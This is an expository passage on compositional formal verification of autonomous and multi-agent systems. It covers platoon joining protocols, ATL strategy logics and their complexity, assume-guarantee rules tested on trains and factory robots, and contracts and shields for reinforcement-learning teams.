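For a leader and three other vehicles, UPPAAL checked these properties in less than three seconds:

- A vehicle receives the leader's agreement only after the vehicle that has to make room has opened the gap.
- A request to join always leads to that vehicle opening the gap.
- When a vehicle has finished joining, the gap has closed again.
- A vehicle that completes the joining procedure takes between 50 and 90 seconds, and one that completes the leaving procedure takes between 30 and 50.

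The check is fast because the leader handles only one request at a time, which leaves few ways for the vehicles' steps to interleave. This rule also prevents a vehicle from leaving while the one right behind it is making room for another to join, which would be dangerous.

The time limits do not follow from the durations that Kamali and colleagues list. Opening or closing a gap takes 5 to 15 seconds, changing lane 15 to 25, and approaching the vehicle ahead 5 to 15. By their description, joining consists of opening a gap, changing lane, approaching and closing the gap, which adds up to 30 to 70 seconds, but the limits are 50 and 90. Leaving adds up to 20 to 40 seconds, but the limits are 30 and 50. The UPPAAL model must therefore contain longer durations or further delays, and anyone who wants to reuse the limits would have to find out which.

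The time limits also apply only to manoeuvres that succeed. If a driver fails to change lane, the leader waits until the time is up, restores the normal spacing and accepts the next request.

### Joining the two results

Each check uses a simplified version of what the other examines in detail. Write V for a vehicle with its controls and surroundings, A for its agent, and C for the communication between two vehicles. V* and C* are the versions without timing, and A° is the agent reduced to its inputs and outputs. The sign ‖ means "running together with". The theorem that joins the results is then:

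```
V1* ‖ A1 ‖ C*              satisfies the decision properties
V2* ‖ A2 ‖ C*              satisfies the decision properties
V1 ‖ A1° ‖ C ‖ A2° ‖ V2    satisfies the timing properties
------------------------------------------------------------
V1 ‖ A1 ‖ C ‖ A2 ‖ V2      satisfies both
```

Removing time limits only adds possible runs, so a decision property that holds on every run of V1* and C* also holds on every run of V1 and C. Each decision property concerns the beliefs, goals and actions of only one agent, so the verifier can check the agents separately.

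The timing properties carry over because the agent's reasoning takes practically no time compared with driving. Replacing the agent with its inputs and outputs therefore leaves the timing unchanged, as long as the automaton gives the same outputs in the same order. Whether it does depends on how well the 34 states were manually reduced to 29.

The theorem also limits which properties one can prove. A property can combine a claim about timing with a claim about belief, as in "The manoeuvre finishes within 5 seconds, and the vehicle believes that it has started", because each of the two checks covers one half. It can't set a deadline for a belief, as in "Within 5 seconds, the vehicle believes that the manoeuvre has started", so the method can't show that a vehicle notices something in time.

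The first version of V* simplified too much, because every request for a lane change led to the belief that the vehicle had changed lane. The agent had no plans for a failed lane change, but Agent JPF couldn't detect this because no failure ever occurred in the model. The theorem did not apply because V* did not allow everything that a real vehicle can do. Kamali and colleagues discovered the mistake in a driving simulator and then corrected both the model and the agent.

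The proof also assumes reliable communication. If messages arrive late, a platoon should keep a safe formation until the connection recovers, or break up if it doesn't. The verified program contains neither procedure, because adding them made the state space so large that Agent JPF couldn't verify any property. The results cover joining and leaving under normal conditions, but not during communication delays, when a wrong decision could do the most harm.

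### Adding a controller for lane changes

*Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time* (Kamali, Linker and Fisher, 2018) adds a controller that decides whether there is room to change lane. Each vehicle has a reservation, which is the space it occupies plus its braking distance. Before changing lane, a vehicle claims a space in the next lane, much as a driver signals. It may turn the claim into a reservation only if the claim does not overlap any other vehicle's claim or reservation.

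The researchers didn't run Agent JPF again because the new controller exchanges the same messages with the agent in the same order. They used UPPAAL to show that the system cannot get stuck, that joining and leaving remain possible, and that the old time limits still hold. "Possible" means that at least one run succeeds, so a platoon in which joining almost always failed would also pass this check. They say the agent program can be reused with "only minor changes", but strictly speaking, any change means that Agent JPF has not checked the code that now runs.

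For the lane changes, they reused a proof done in the proof assistant Isabelle that no two reservations ever overlap. The proof assumes that all vehicles keep their distance and follow the rule about claims. The platoon's controllers follow that rule, but an ordinary driver who cuts in does not.

### Correct decisions and bad outcomes

Agent JPF's results concern what an agent chooses given its beliefs. As *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* explains, the verifier proves that the agent never believes that something bad happens, rather than that nothing bad ever happens. Likewise, the verifier proves that the agent eventually believes that something good has happened, rather than that it eventually happens.

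One could object that this is too weak, since a false belief can still lead to a crash. A sensor stuck on "safe" even makes the cruise control formula easier to satisfy, because the car then always believes it is safe.

The same paper defends this approach by arguing that no proof can guarantee what happens in the real world, because every proof about the world is about a model of it. The model's assumptions can be so deep in its code that even the people who wrote it overlook them. It is therefore better to prove how the agent decides for any input and to add assumptions about the world as explicit premises. The agent also usually replaces a human pilot or operator, while engineers already trust the control system underneath. So they most need to know whether the agent would ever deliberately choose something it believes to be unsafe.

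In the example of a robot searching a grid of nine squares for a person, Agent JPF proved that if the robot never believes it sees the person, it eventually believes it has visited every square. Concluding that the robot actually finds the person requires three more premises: its sensors detect a person exactly when both are in the same square, it is always where it believes it is, and the person does not move. An automatic prover then derives the conclusion. Without the third premise, the proof fails because the robot and the person could keep missing each other.

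This is a good defence of the method when the inputs are unrestricted. It is weaker for the platoon, where the check was feasible only with a model of plausible inputs. That model contained the hidden assumption that lane changes always succeed, which is the danger described in the defence.

Visible premises can also be wrong. The cruise control agent receives the belief `safe` from a calculation that Loos and colleagues had used in a proof that cars do not collide. *Practical Verification* prints the condition as follows, where x and v are the position and speed of the following car (f) and the leading car (l):

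```
x_f + v_f²/(2b) + (A/b + 1) × (A/2 × ε²)  <  x_l + v_l²/(2B)
```

A is the greatest acceleration, b the weakest braking, B the strongest braking, and ε the longest reaction time. Suppose both cars travel at 30 metres per second, b and B are 5 m/s², A is 2 m/s², and ε is one second. The speed terms cancel, and any gap of more than 1.4 metres counts as safe. But if the cars are 1.5 metres apart and the leading car brakes, it covers 27.5 metres in the next second, while the following car covers at least 30 before it reacts, so they collide.

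The printed condition omits the distance that the following car covers at its current speed before it reacts. Adding this distance, ε × v_f, inside the last bracket raises the required gap to 43.4 metres. The error may exist only in print, but Agent JPF would give the same result with either condition, because it checks only that the car believes `safe` whenever it accelerates. The verifier has to establish separately that this belief is true, which is even harder when the belief comes from a learned model.

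### A contract for each software module

A robot's software has many modules besides the agent that makes decisions, and no single verification tool suits them all. Cardoso, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Compositional Verification for Modular Robotic Systems*, propose giving each module a contract in first-order logic, which can express "for all" and "there is". Verifiers can then check each module against its contract with whichever method suits it, including testing. The paper's example is a robot for remote inspection.

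*A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (2022) develops the idea for the Robot Operating System (ROS), in which a robot's software consists of separate programs, called nodes, that exchange messages. One node in its case study is a radiation sensor. An invented contract for such a node might be:

```
Assumption:  every reading r that arrives is at least 0
Guarantee:   for every reading r, the node reports "danger"
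             if and only if r is greater than 100
```

The sensor was verified with Hoare logic, a method for proving that if one condition holds before a piece of code runs, another holds afterwards. A contract of this kind translates easily into such a pair of conditions. Verifying an agent's decisions might instead require a model checker such as Agent JPF.

Kamali and colleagues keep every part of the system in each platoon check and simplify the parts that are not of interest. This avoids having to work out a guarantee for each component, but it gives the model checker more states to search. Contracts instead replace a module's neighbours with their guarantees in its check. The verifier then has to show that these guarantees satisfy the module's assumptions.

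Mixing verification methods also produces evidence of uneven strength. If a proof about the whole robot relies on a module that has only been tested, an untested input to that module could make the conclusion false. Cardoso and colleagues therefore discuss how to define a level of confidence for each component's verification. The ROS method also includes a tool called VANDA, which generates runtime monitors from the contracts. If a contract had guaranteed that each of the platoon's lane changes finishes within 25 seconds, a monitor would have reported the first failure.

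## Delivery robots that must have a joint strategy

Agent JPF checked the platoon's finished program and showed what the vehicles will do. Before anyone writes a program, a designer may want to know whether the task is possible. For example, several robots with small batteries may have to carry packages from a factory's production line to its storage area. The designer needs to know whether they can deliver a package before any battery runs flat, whatever the rest of the factory does.

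A claim about what agents will do covers every run of a given program, whereas a team can bring about a goal if it has some way of choosing its actions that leads to the goal however everyone else acts. Laroussinie (2010) points out that classical temporal logics can't easily express this combination of "there is" a strategy and "for all" actions by others.

Many tools for robot teams deal only with what the agents will do. *Modelling and Verification of Reconfigurable Multi-Agent Systems* (Abd Alrahman and Piterman, 2021) describes an assembly line that broadcasts a request for robots, recruits those not yet on a team, and starts assembly once the whole team is ready. The model checker presented in *R-CHECK* (Abd Alrahman, Azzopardi and Piterman, 2022) can verify that such robots follow their protocol in every run, but the model must already include the robots' behaviour.

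Being able to deliver a package doesn't give a robot the proactive property "eventually deliver", because it may never set out. However, Jamroga, Kurpiewski and Mikulski (2025) note in *Towards Assume-Guarantee Verification of Abilities in Stochastic Multi-Agent Systems* that all known algorithms for checking abilities in the logic described next can also output a strategy, which is a rule that tells an agent what to do in each situation. A robot that follows a strategy for delivering has the proactive property.

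### A logic of what agents can achieve

Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman (2002), in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*, treat a run as the outcome of a game between a team and everyone else. Their logic, ATL, adds one operator to those introduced earlier. The formula ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ φ means that the agents in the team C have a joint strategy that makes φ true in every run in which they follow it. Mikulski and colleagues give two examples:

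```
⟨⟨taxi⟩⟩ G ¬fatality
⟨⟨taxi, passenger⟩⟩ F destination
```

The first formula means that an autonomous taxi can drive so that nobody is ever killed. The second means that the taxi and its passenger can together ensure that they arrive, whatever the other agents do. Staying parked might satisfy the first formula, but not the second.

In ATL, a single temporal operator such as G or F follows each ⟨⟨C⟩⟩. The larger logic ATL* allows any temporal formula there, including "always eventually".

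### What an agent sees and remembers

Suppose a robot stands in a corridor, and a package lies in either the left bay or the right bay, but the robot can't see which. In each case, some action leads to the package. But a strategy may depend only on what the robot observes, so it has to prescribe the same action in both cases.

Whether the robot can reach the package in one trip then depends on the definition of "can". Under the objective definition, a strategy only has to work from the actual state. If the package is on the left, "go left" works, even though the robot cannot know that the package is there. Under the subjective definition, a strategy must work from every state the robot considers possible, and no such strategy exists.

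If the robot may come back and try again, one that remembers finding the left bay empty can go right the second time. A memoryless robot makes the same observation in the corridor each time, so it always goes left.

### How hard the question is

Alur and colleagues showed that when agents see everything, the time needed to check an ATL formula grows only in proportion to the size of the model and the length of the formula. For ATL*, they showed that the time is doubly exponential.

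*I Would If I Could* (2026) describes the standard algorithm for agents that see only part of the state and have no memory. The algorithm guesses a strategy, removes all the transitions that the strategy never uses, and checks whether every remaining path reaches the goal. The removal and the check are quick, but there can be an enormous number of strategies. A robot with three actions and 20 observations has 3²⁰ strategies, or about 3.5 billion, and two such robots have about 12 billion billion joint strategies. In general, a program can't build a strategy one state at a time, because a choice made for one state applies to every other state that looks the same to the agent.

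For ATL, with a model that lists every state, the results are:

| What agents see | What they remember | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | Makes no difference | Linear time |
| Part of the state | Nothing | Δ₂P-complete |
| Part of the state (one agent) | Everything | EXPTIME-complete |
| Part of the state (a team) | Everything | Undecidable |

Δ₂P contains the problems that a program could solve in polynomial time if it got instant answers to questions such as "is there a strategy that passes this check?". Nobody knows how to solve all of them in polynomial time without those answers. If a problem is EXPTIME-complete, any correct algorithm for it needs exponential time on some inputs.

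Undecidable means no program can give the right answer for every model and every goal. For a single agent, we can summarise the past as the set of states the agent might now be in, and there are only finitely many of these sets. For several agents that see different things, no such summary works in general, because what one agent should do may depend on what another has seen. A designer may still settle the question for a particular team, but any tool will fail to answer in some cases.

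These results also understate the difficulty for practical tools. *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Systems* (He, Mittelmann and colleagues, 2026) explains that people describe a model with variables instead of listing its states one by one, and 30 yes-or-no variables are enough to describe over a billion states. Measured against the length of such a description, checking ATL for memoryless agents with partial information is complete for P^NEXP, a much harder class where exponential time is unavoidable in the worst case. This corrects an earlier paper that had put the problem in NEXP. The 2026 paper also shows that, under the subjective definition, the problem is just as hard when the agents only have to achieve something in a single step.

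These are all worst cases, and some practical models are much easier. But a tool that has to search the strategies of a whole team soon runs out of time or memory, so Mikulski and colleagues divide the search.

### A rule for individual strategies

Mikulski and colleagues give each agent i in the team its own goal ψᵢ and an assumption Aᵢ, which is a simplified model of its neighbours. Neighbours are agents that share variables with it, and the verifier can choose to include the neighbours' neighbours and so on. The rule is:

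```
for each i in C:   agent i ‖ A_i  satisfies  ⟨⟨i⟩⟩ ψ_i
for each i in C:   the neighbours of i guarantee A_i
--------------------------------------------------------
the whole system satisfies  ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ (all the ψ_i together)
```

The neighbours guarantee the assumption Aᵢ if each of their runs matches some run of Aᵢ, ignoring irrelevant variables and repeated states. An assumption may include a liveness condition, such as a light turning green again and again.

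The rule is sound because each agent's strategy works against everything that its assumption Aᵢ allows, and its neighbours always satisfy that assumption. So if all the agents follow their strategies at once, they achieve all the goals. The neighbours have to guarantee Aᵢ whatever strategies they follow, so the reasoning isn't circular, but an agent also can't rely on a partner choosing to cooperate.

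### Two trains and a tunnel

Mikulski and colleagues illustrate this limitation with two trains that share a tunnel. Each train is waiting at the entrance, in the tunnel, or away from it. A controller operates a light with three settings: red, green for train 1, and green for train 2. A train can enter and leave the tunnel only while the light is green for it. The controller can turn the light from red to green for a train that is waiting, and back to red once that train is away. Each train can see the light but not the other train.

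The trains' shared goal is for each of them to pass through the tunnel again and again, but the controller could keep choosing the same train. To prevent this, they use a strategy in which each train, after leaving the tunnel, returns to the entrance only when the light is green for the other train. The controller can't give a train a green light while it is away, so the trains take turns.

In one possible run, however, everything stops. Train 2 leaves the tunnel, and the light turns red before train 1 has returned to the entrance. Train 1 is waiting for train 2's green light, train 2 is waiting for train 1's, and the controller is waiting for a train at the entrance. This doesn't count against the strategy, because the definition Mikulski and colleagues use covers only runs that go on forever. *Approximate Verification of Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information Using Local Models*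 (Kurpiewski, Jamroga and Kim, 2025) uses a different convention for a similar kind of model. It adds an idle step wherever the agents' choices block every event, so the stuck run would also go on forever and the trains' strategy would fail.

With the original definition, the rule can prove the related statement that the trains can make the light turn green for each of them again and again. Train 2 ensures that train 1 gets its green lights. After each passage, train 2 stays away until the light has been green for train 1, so train 2 can never get two green lights in a row. Train 1 does the same for train 2. Each proof assumes only that the light alternates between red and green for one of the trains, which the controller guarantees.

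The rule can't prove that the trains pass through the tunnel again and again, although this is also true under the same definition. Train 2 can't ensure train 1's passages because it can't observe train 1's position. Train 1 would have to ensure them, but it can't do so alone, since the light might stay green for train 2 or alternate forever between that and red.

A stronger assumption doesn't help. If train 1 could assume that its light turns green again and again, it could always pass. But its neighbours would have to guarantee this, and they don't, because train 2 might get every green light if it always hurried back to the entrance. The goal is achievable only because train 2 chooses to hold back, and the rule doesn't account for that choice. Mikulski and colleagues planned to extend assumptions to include what an agent knows about its partners' abilities.

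### A rule for groups

The other rule divides the team into groups. Each group needs a joint strategy that achieves its members' goals if a certain assumption holds, and the group's neighbours must guarantee that assumption. Agents in the same group can rely on one another's strategies, so the proof succeeds if the two trains form a group.

For the trains this saves nothing, because the two trains and the controller are the whole system. Mikulski and colleagues prove that the group rule is complete, meaning that for any true statement of the right form, some division into groups will prove it. But their proof puts the whole team into one group and all the other agents into its assumption, so the premise is the original question in different notation. They describe this completeness as rather weak.

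The rules help when a team consists of small groups that cooperate internally and need little from each other. The assumptions can then be exponentially smaller than the full model. In the worst case, they grow until the check is as hard as it would be without the rules.

For agents with memory, the individual rule is also useful because it replaces an undecidable question about a team with several EXPTIME-complete questions about single agents. An algorithm based on the rule always finishes, but it may fail to find a joint strategy that exists.

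### The factory experiment

Mikulski and colleagues tested both rules on robots that deliver packages in a factory. In the first experiment, a team R had to keep every robot's energy above zero until at least one package reached the storage area. With U for "until", the formula is:

```
⟨⟨R⟩⟩ ( every robot's energy > 0   U   delivered )
```

The individual rule needs a separate goal for each robot, and nothing in the formula determines what these should be. Mikulski and colleagues guessed that the first robot had enough energy to deliver a package alone, which gave:

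```
⟨⟨r1⟩⟩ F delivered
⟨⟨ri⟩⟩ G (energy of ri > 0)      for every other robot ri
```

If these are all true, so is the original formula. The goal for the first robot doesn't mention its energy, so this step also requires that a robot without energy can't deliver anything. The original formula can be true even when one of the checks fails. If no robot could make the whole journey but two could do it by passing the package on, the team would have a joint strategy, but the check of the first robot's goal would fail.

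They checked both the whole system and the divided one with two methods, a depth-first search for a strategy and an approximation that is faster in some cases but can end without an answer.

| Robots, locations, starting energy | States (whole) | Search (whole) | Approximation (whole) | States (divided) | Search (divided) | Approximation (divided) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2 | 8,170 | under 0.01 s | 0.6 s, no answer | 1,356 | under 0.01 s | under 0.01 s, answer |
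| 2, 3, 3 | 110,000 | 0.02 s | 13 s, no answer | 9,116 | under 0.01 s | 0.5 s, answer |
| 3, 2, 2 | 550,000 | timed out | timed out | 27,000 | under 0.01 s | 3 s, answer |
| 3, 3, 3 | out of memory | – | – | 440,000 | under 0.01 s | 58 s, answer |
| 4, 2, 2 | out of memory | – | – | 520,000 | timed out | timed out |

Dividing the check made the smallest model six times smaller and the model with 550,000 states about 20 times smaller. Only the divided check could handle the third and fourth models. Both checks timed out with four robots, so dividing the check made it possible to verify systems with about one more robot.

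The approximation never gave an answer for the whole system, but it gave one for the divided system whenever it finished. Mikulski and colleagues explain that the approximation works well for single agents and poorly for teams, so it is well suited to a rule that replaces the team's goal with individual goals.

In the second experiment, half of the robots started in one part of the factory and half in another. Depending on its starting energy, a robot might not be able to get from the production line to storage alone, so the robots had to work in pairs. Every pair had to deliver at least one package, and this time the goal could be divided into one goal per pair. With two robots, the pair is the whole team, so dividing the check saved nothing, and one such model had 3,409 states either way. With four robots, the whole system no longer fitted into memory, while the divided check had 48,000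 states. The search also finished for six robots, with 580,000 states in 0.36 seconds, but not for eight. The approximation gave no answer for any of these models, because each check still concerned a team of two.

The search times are very short because a search can stop as soon as it finds one strategy that works. To show that there is none, it has to rule out every strategy. *A Model Checker for Natural Strategic Ability* (2024) reports this problem for a tool that looks only for strategies up to a chosen level of complexity. The tool has to generate every strategy up to that level before it can return a negative answer.

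### Generating the assumptions

To use either rule, someone has to find the assumptions and split the goal. The tool presented in *STV+AGR* (Kurpiewski, Mikulski and Jamroga, 2022) finds the assumptions automatically. For a given agent, it combines the models of all agents within a chosen distance, then removes every variable that isn't an input to that agent. The user still has to divide the agents into groups and write a goal for each group that contains team members.

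Kurpiewski and colleagues tested the tool on a small election. Each voter votes for candidate 1 or 2 and decides whether to tell a coercer, who then decides whether to punish the voter. The goal was for one voter to ensure that they would be punished only after voting for candidate 1, which they can do simply by voting for candidate 1. The team consisted of one agent, so the goal didn't need splitting and the test didn't cover the harder of the two tasks.

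| Voters | States (whole) | States (divided) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 529 | 161 |
| 3 | 12,167 | 1,127 |
| 4 | 279,000 (check ran out of memory) | 7,889 |
| 5 | out of memory | 55,200 |

Each additional voter multiplies the size of the whole model by 23 and the size of the divided model by 7. The generated assumptions therefore slow the growth considerably, but it remains exponential.

Kurpiewski, Jamroga and Kim check a voter's ability on a model that contains only that voter's own states. They use UPPAAL to find which moves between these states are possible in the full system. If the check succeeds, the voter also has the ability in the full system, but a failed check is inconclusive.

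Checking the full model took 2,659 seconds with five voters and exceeded the two-hour limit with six. Checking the local model took less than a hundredth of a second regardless of the number of voters. Most of the computation instead went into building the local model, which took over an hour for eight voters. In a variant that lets voters change their vote, an optimised method built the local model for nine voters in about 19 seconds and for 50 in under a minute.

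The method covers only single agents and goals that the agent can itself observe, so it can't yet check the robots' joint delivery. A verifier could still use it for some of the individual goals.

### Teams that succeed only most of the time

A real robot's strategy may usually work but sometimes fail, for example because a wheel slips. Jamroga and colleagues extend the rules to such systems. They argue that individual probabilities of success can't simply be combined, and give an example in which two agents can each reach their own goal with probability 0.9, but no run reaches both goals.

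The numbers in this example can't be right. If each strategy fails with probability at most 0.1 whatever the other agent does, then when both agents follow their strategies, at least one fails with probability at most 0.2, so both goals are reached with probability at least 0.8. The problem can occur with lower probabilities, though. If a coin toss decides which of the two goals is reached, each agent reaches its goal with probability 0.5, but they never both succeed.

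Jamroga and colleagues handle strategy and chance in separate steps. The verifier first proves that each agent has a strategy that is certain to achieve some intermediate goal. It then fixes those strategies and calculates the probability that the team achieves its full goal. This calculation has to consider all the agents together, but it is much easier because it doesn't involve searching for strategies. They still say that finding the right assumptions and splitting the goal are among the main challenges, as Mikulski and colleagues did.

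Other recent work broadens the range of team properties that can be studied. *ATL*AS* (2025) presents a tool for ATL* that also covers finite runs, and Jamroga, Kwiatkowska and colleagues combine strategies with probabilities and continuous time. Dewes and Dimitrova (2025), in *Contract-Based Design and Verification of Multi-Agent Systems with Quantitative Temporal Requirements*, use contracts for requirements that a team can meet to varying degrees. Their contracts describe how the agents coordinate to get the best result however the outside world behaves. The individual rule can't express this kind of cooperation for the trains.

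### Assumptions that nobody writes down in advance

In *Formal Foundations of Agentic Business Process Management* (2026), each agent assumes that the others will do the best they can for their own goals, and what is best for them depends on what they assume about the rest. The paper expresses this as a set of equations, one per agent, and takes the largest sets of strategies that satisfy all of them. The designer only has to supply the goals, because the agents' assumptions follow from them, but finding a strategy is 2EXPTIME-complete.

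In *Let's Talk This Out*, Reinecke and Schupp (2026) instead let components negotiate their assumptions while the system runs. They point out that existing methods for learning assumptions work during development and need an oracle that supplies the correct answers. In their method, a component that can't meet its target works out which of its assumptions is responsible and what range of values would be acceptable. It sends this range to the component that controls the value, which either chooses a new value from it or refuses.

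Their demonstration is a chain of three components. A wind turbine must produce within 1 unit of a production goal, a controller must keep that goal within 1 unit of consumption, and a household must run at least two of its three appliances and runs as many as it can. At first, consumption and the goal are both 6.5 units. When the wind speed falls to 3, the turbine can produce only 2.55, so it requests a goal of at most 3.55 from the controller. The controller then requests that the household use at most 4.55. The household switches off one appliance and uses 4.5, and the controller sets the goal to 3.55.

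This settles the values of a few shared variables, but not multi-step strategies, and each component needs an exact model of how those variables affect it. Sometimes no solution exists. For example, at a wind speed of 1, the household could use at most 2.85 units, but its two smallest appliances need 3.5, so it refuses.

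## Agents whose behaviour is learned

Agent JPF can check a platooning vehicle because the vehicle's decisions come from plans, which a program can run on every listed input. Many agents have no such plans. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and gradually learns to prefer the actions that bring higher rewards. The result is a policy, which maps what the agent observes to an action. A small policy can be a table, but larger ones are usually neural networks, which are long calculations whose weights are set by training. Nobody can read millions of weights and tell whether a robot will always go through a gate when it opens.

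A learned component can still have a contract, but the evidence for it comes in three strengths:

- *Proved for all inputs*: the property holds whatever the learned part receives, or whatever it does.
- *Proved if the learned part meets its assumption*: the proof covers the rest of the system, and somebody still has to show that the learned part behaves as assumed.
- *Observed in tests*: the property held in the runs that somebody tried.

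### Proving a property of a network

For a small network, a program can sometimes prove a property for all inputs. Take a network with one input x and the output max(0, x) + max(0, 1 − x), where x lies between −1 and 2. Each term is at most 2, so a quick estimate shows only that the output is at most 4. Splitting the problem by which terms are zero gives a better answer:

- If neither term is zero, the output is x + 1 − x = 1.
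- If only the first is zero, the output is 1 − x, which is at most 2.
- If only the second is zero, the output is x, which is also at most 2.
- Both can't be zero, because x would have to be at most 0 and at least 1.

The output is therefore never more than 2. With 50 such terms there are up to 2⁵⁰ cases, about a million billion, so practical tools estimate many cases together and split them only where the estimate is too rough. Researchers compare these tools in a yearly competition. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report eight teams and 25 sets of problems in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe the next round in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

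Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) say in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* that such verification generally works only for networks of modest size. Cameras add another difficulty, because a proof about "all pictures of a taxiway" needs an exact definition of which arrays of pixels count as such pictures.

### A contract for each event

*Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams* (Klukas and Neary, 2026) divides a team's task into contracts that different agents can learn to satisfy. Its running example is Chess-Maze, in which a king, a rook and a knight move through a maze roughly as they would on a chessboard. They press coloured plates to open gates, some of which need two plates pressed at once, and the king has to reach a throne. An automaton, this time without clocks,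 describes the two routes by which the team can succeed.

Each contract covers one event, such as pressing the yellow plate, and an agent can take on several contracts. If the team has to press the same plate twice, each press gets its own contract. This matters in the maze because at first only the knight can reach the yellow plate, by jumping over walls, but later the rook has to press it while the knight holds the blue one.

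Every contract has a small automaton with three states. Its event is "armed" while the team may still need it, "active" when it can happen next, and "resolved" when the team can no longer need it. If the team takes the lower route, for example, the events on the upper route become resolved. An agent only needs to be told about events that change the status of its own. Klukas and Neary prove that these automata together reproduce the original task exactly, provided the task has a single end state reachable from every other state.

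A contract also sets a deadline t and a required probability p:

```
from every state in which the event can become active:
    P(the agent achieves the event within t steps)  ≥  p
```

This is a reactive property with a deadline and a probability. An outside agent selects the first event, and each completed event triggers the choice of the next, so the team doesn't start on its own initiative.

The agent may assume that the others stay idle and don't interfere while it works. Since the team handles one event at a time, and each event ends in a state that the next contract covers, the success probabilities along a route can be multiplied. A route of six events, each with a success probability of 0.99, succeeds with a probability of at least 0.94. The proof assumes that the learned policies meet their contracts and that idle agents don't interfere.

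### Training the team

Each agent trains on one event at a time, with a reward of 1 for achieving the event and −0.01 otherwise. After each batch of training, 128 test episodes are used to estimate the agent's probability of success. An optimisation program then chooses the route, the agent for each event and the required probabilities that would let the team reach its target with the least further improvement.

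Klukas and Neary report one training run in Chess-Maze, in which a fifth of all moves could go astray and lava disabled any piece that entered it. The program first chose the upper route and assigned the first yellow plate to the king. After about 940,000 steps, the king's estimated probability of success was 0.01 for that plate and 0.55 for the last stretch to the throne. Only the king may finish at the throne, so the program could not replace it there and switched to the lower route. On that route, it reassigned two events to the knight and later another to the rook, which freed the knight for a plate it had to hold.

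After 2.75 million steps, the estimates for the six events listed on the lower route were between 0.98 and 1.00, and their product was about 0.96. The program's target was 95% of the best possible reward, with later rewards counting for less. A team can reach that target only if it finishes with a probability of at least 0.95. The trained team completed the maze in the one run that Klukas and Neary recorded.

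They also compared the method with three others on three tasks. In Cooperative Buttons, three agents press buttons to let one another through, and in Four Buttons, two agents must press four buttons without pressing red before yellow. In Asymmetric Advantages, two cooks on separate sides of a kitchen make and deliver onion soup. Of the three other methods, the Monolithic baseline has every agent learn the full team task, ATAD uses one fixed division of the task, and LOTaD learns which of ten divisions works best.

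With contracts, the team succeeded in every final test on all three tasks, with five training runs per task and 50 final tests per run. The reliability of the other methods varied between tasks. The teams with contracts sometimes needed more steps to finish because their agents take turns. The time for a short training run, in seconds, was:

| Method | Cooperative Buttons | Four Buttons | Asymmetric Advantages |
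|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | 1.1 | 1.9 | 132 |
| LOTaD | 10.2 | 14.7 | 1,369 |
| Monolithic | 10.3 | 14.1 | 1,400 |
| ATAD | 10.8 | 15.7 | 1,447 |

These times don't show how much of the difference comes from contracts. The agents with contracts learned tables, while the other methods trained neural networks, which takes more computation per step. The two implementations also count steps differently, and the runs had a limit on steps instead of a required success rate.

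### How certain the team's success is

The contract requires a certain probability of success from every possible starting state, but the tests estimate an average over sampled starting states. If a policy always fails from one state, and 1% of test episodes start there, the chance that 128 episodes all miss that state is 0.99¹²⁸, or about 28%. Even for the average, 128 successes out of 128 show with 95% confidence only that the probability is above about 0.977. Over six events, the team's success rate could then be as low as 0.87. Klukas and Neary say that their estimates are not certified lower bounds.

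In these grid worlds, the policies are tables and the probabilities of going astray are known, so a program could prove the contracts for the simulated world by calculating the success probability from every starting state. Pieces in Chess-Maze can share a square, but a real robot that stands still in a corridor can block the others, so the proof would not justify the assumption about idle agents in the real world.

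### Training against the worst neighbour

An earlier method lets agents act at the same time. Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2023), in *Assume-Guarantee Reinforcement Learning*, train each agent in a game against an opponent that plays its neighbours. The opponent behaves as badly as it can while still meeting the neighbours' specifications. An agent doesn't see its neighbours' exact states, but it can observe how far they have got with their specifications. For two agents, the bound on joint success is:

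```
P(both agents succeed)  ≥  v1 × v2
```

Here v1 is the probability that agent 1 succeeds against the worst permitted behaviour of agent 2, and v2 is the corresponding probability for agent 2. If v1 is 0.95 and v2 is 0.90, both agents succeed with probability at least 0.855. The proof goes step by step, which avoids the circular reasoning of assuming, for each agent, that the other succeeds.

The opponent must be able to choose each move after seeing the agent's random outcomes so far. Kazemi and colleagues also state the bound with the neighbour's whole run fixed in advance, and in that form it can fail. Suppose both agents toss a coin, and agent 1 succeeds if the coins match and agent 2 if they differ. Against any fixed result of the other coin, each agent succeeds with probability 0.5, so the bound would put the probability of joint success at 0.25 or more, but they can never both succeed.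 An opponent that sees the agent's coin before choosing its own can always make the agent fail, so both values are 0 and the bound is correct.

The training algorithm uses the version of the game in which the opponent can react. A learned estimate of v1 can still be wrong, and Kazemi and colleagues checked their policies with 1,000 simulations in two of their three examples. One example has 16 rooms in a circle. Each room must stay between 17 and 23 degrees for 40 steps and be between 21 and 22 degrees at some point. Because the rooms are alike, the researchers trained a policy on three rooms and used it for all 16. The other example has nine traffic lights, and every queue must stay at or below 20 cars for 100 steps.

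Klukas and Neary's method does not let agents act simultaneously, but it does let them swap tasks. In both methods, the rule for combining the agents is proved, while the numbers it uses come from training and tests.

### Restricting the actions before training

A *shield* can make safety independent of what an agent learns by removing unsafe actions from the agent's options before it chooses. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) gives an example in which two agents each choose 0 or 1, and the only unsafe outcome is both choosing 1. If neither agent can rely on the other, both shields must forbid 1. But if agent 2 has a contract to always choose 0, agent 1's shield can allow 1.

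The method checks all the agents' guarantees together. It searches for a set of states in which every agent has at least one permitted action and every combination of permitted actions keeps the system in the set. If the system starts in such a set, it never leaves, so the guarantees can depend on one another without making the proof circular.

In one benchmark, two agents hold doors open by standing on plates while a third, the runner, goes through. The safety requirement is that the runner always has a way back until the team reaches the goal. The runner's shield has to keep it away from the doors unless the other two agents promise to stay on their plates. Across the six benchmarks, the search covered up to 12,001 combinations of promises and proved up to 390 of them safe.

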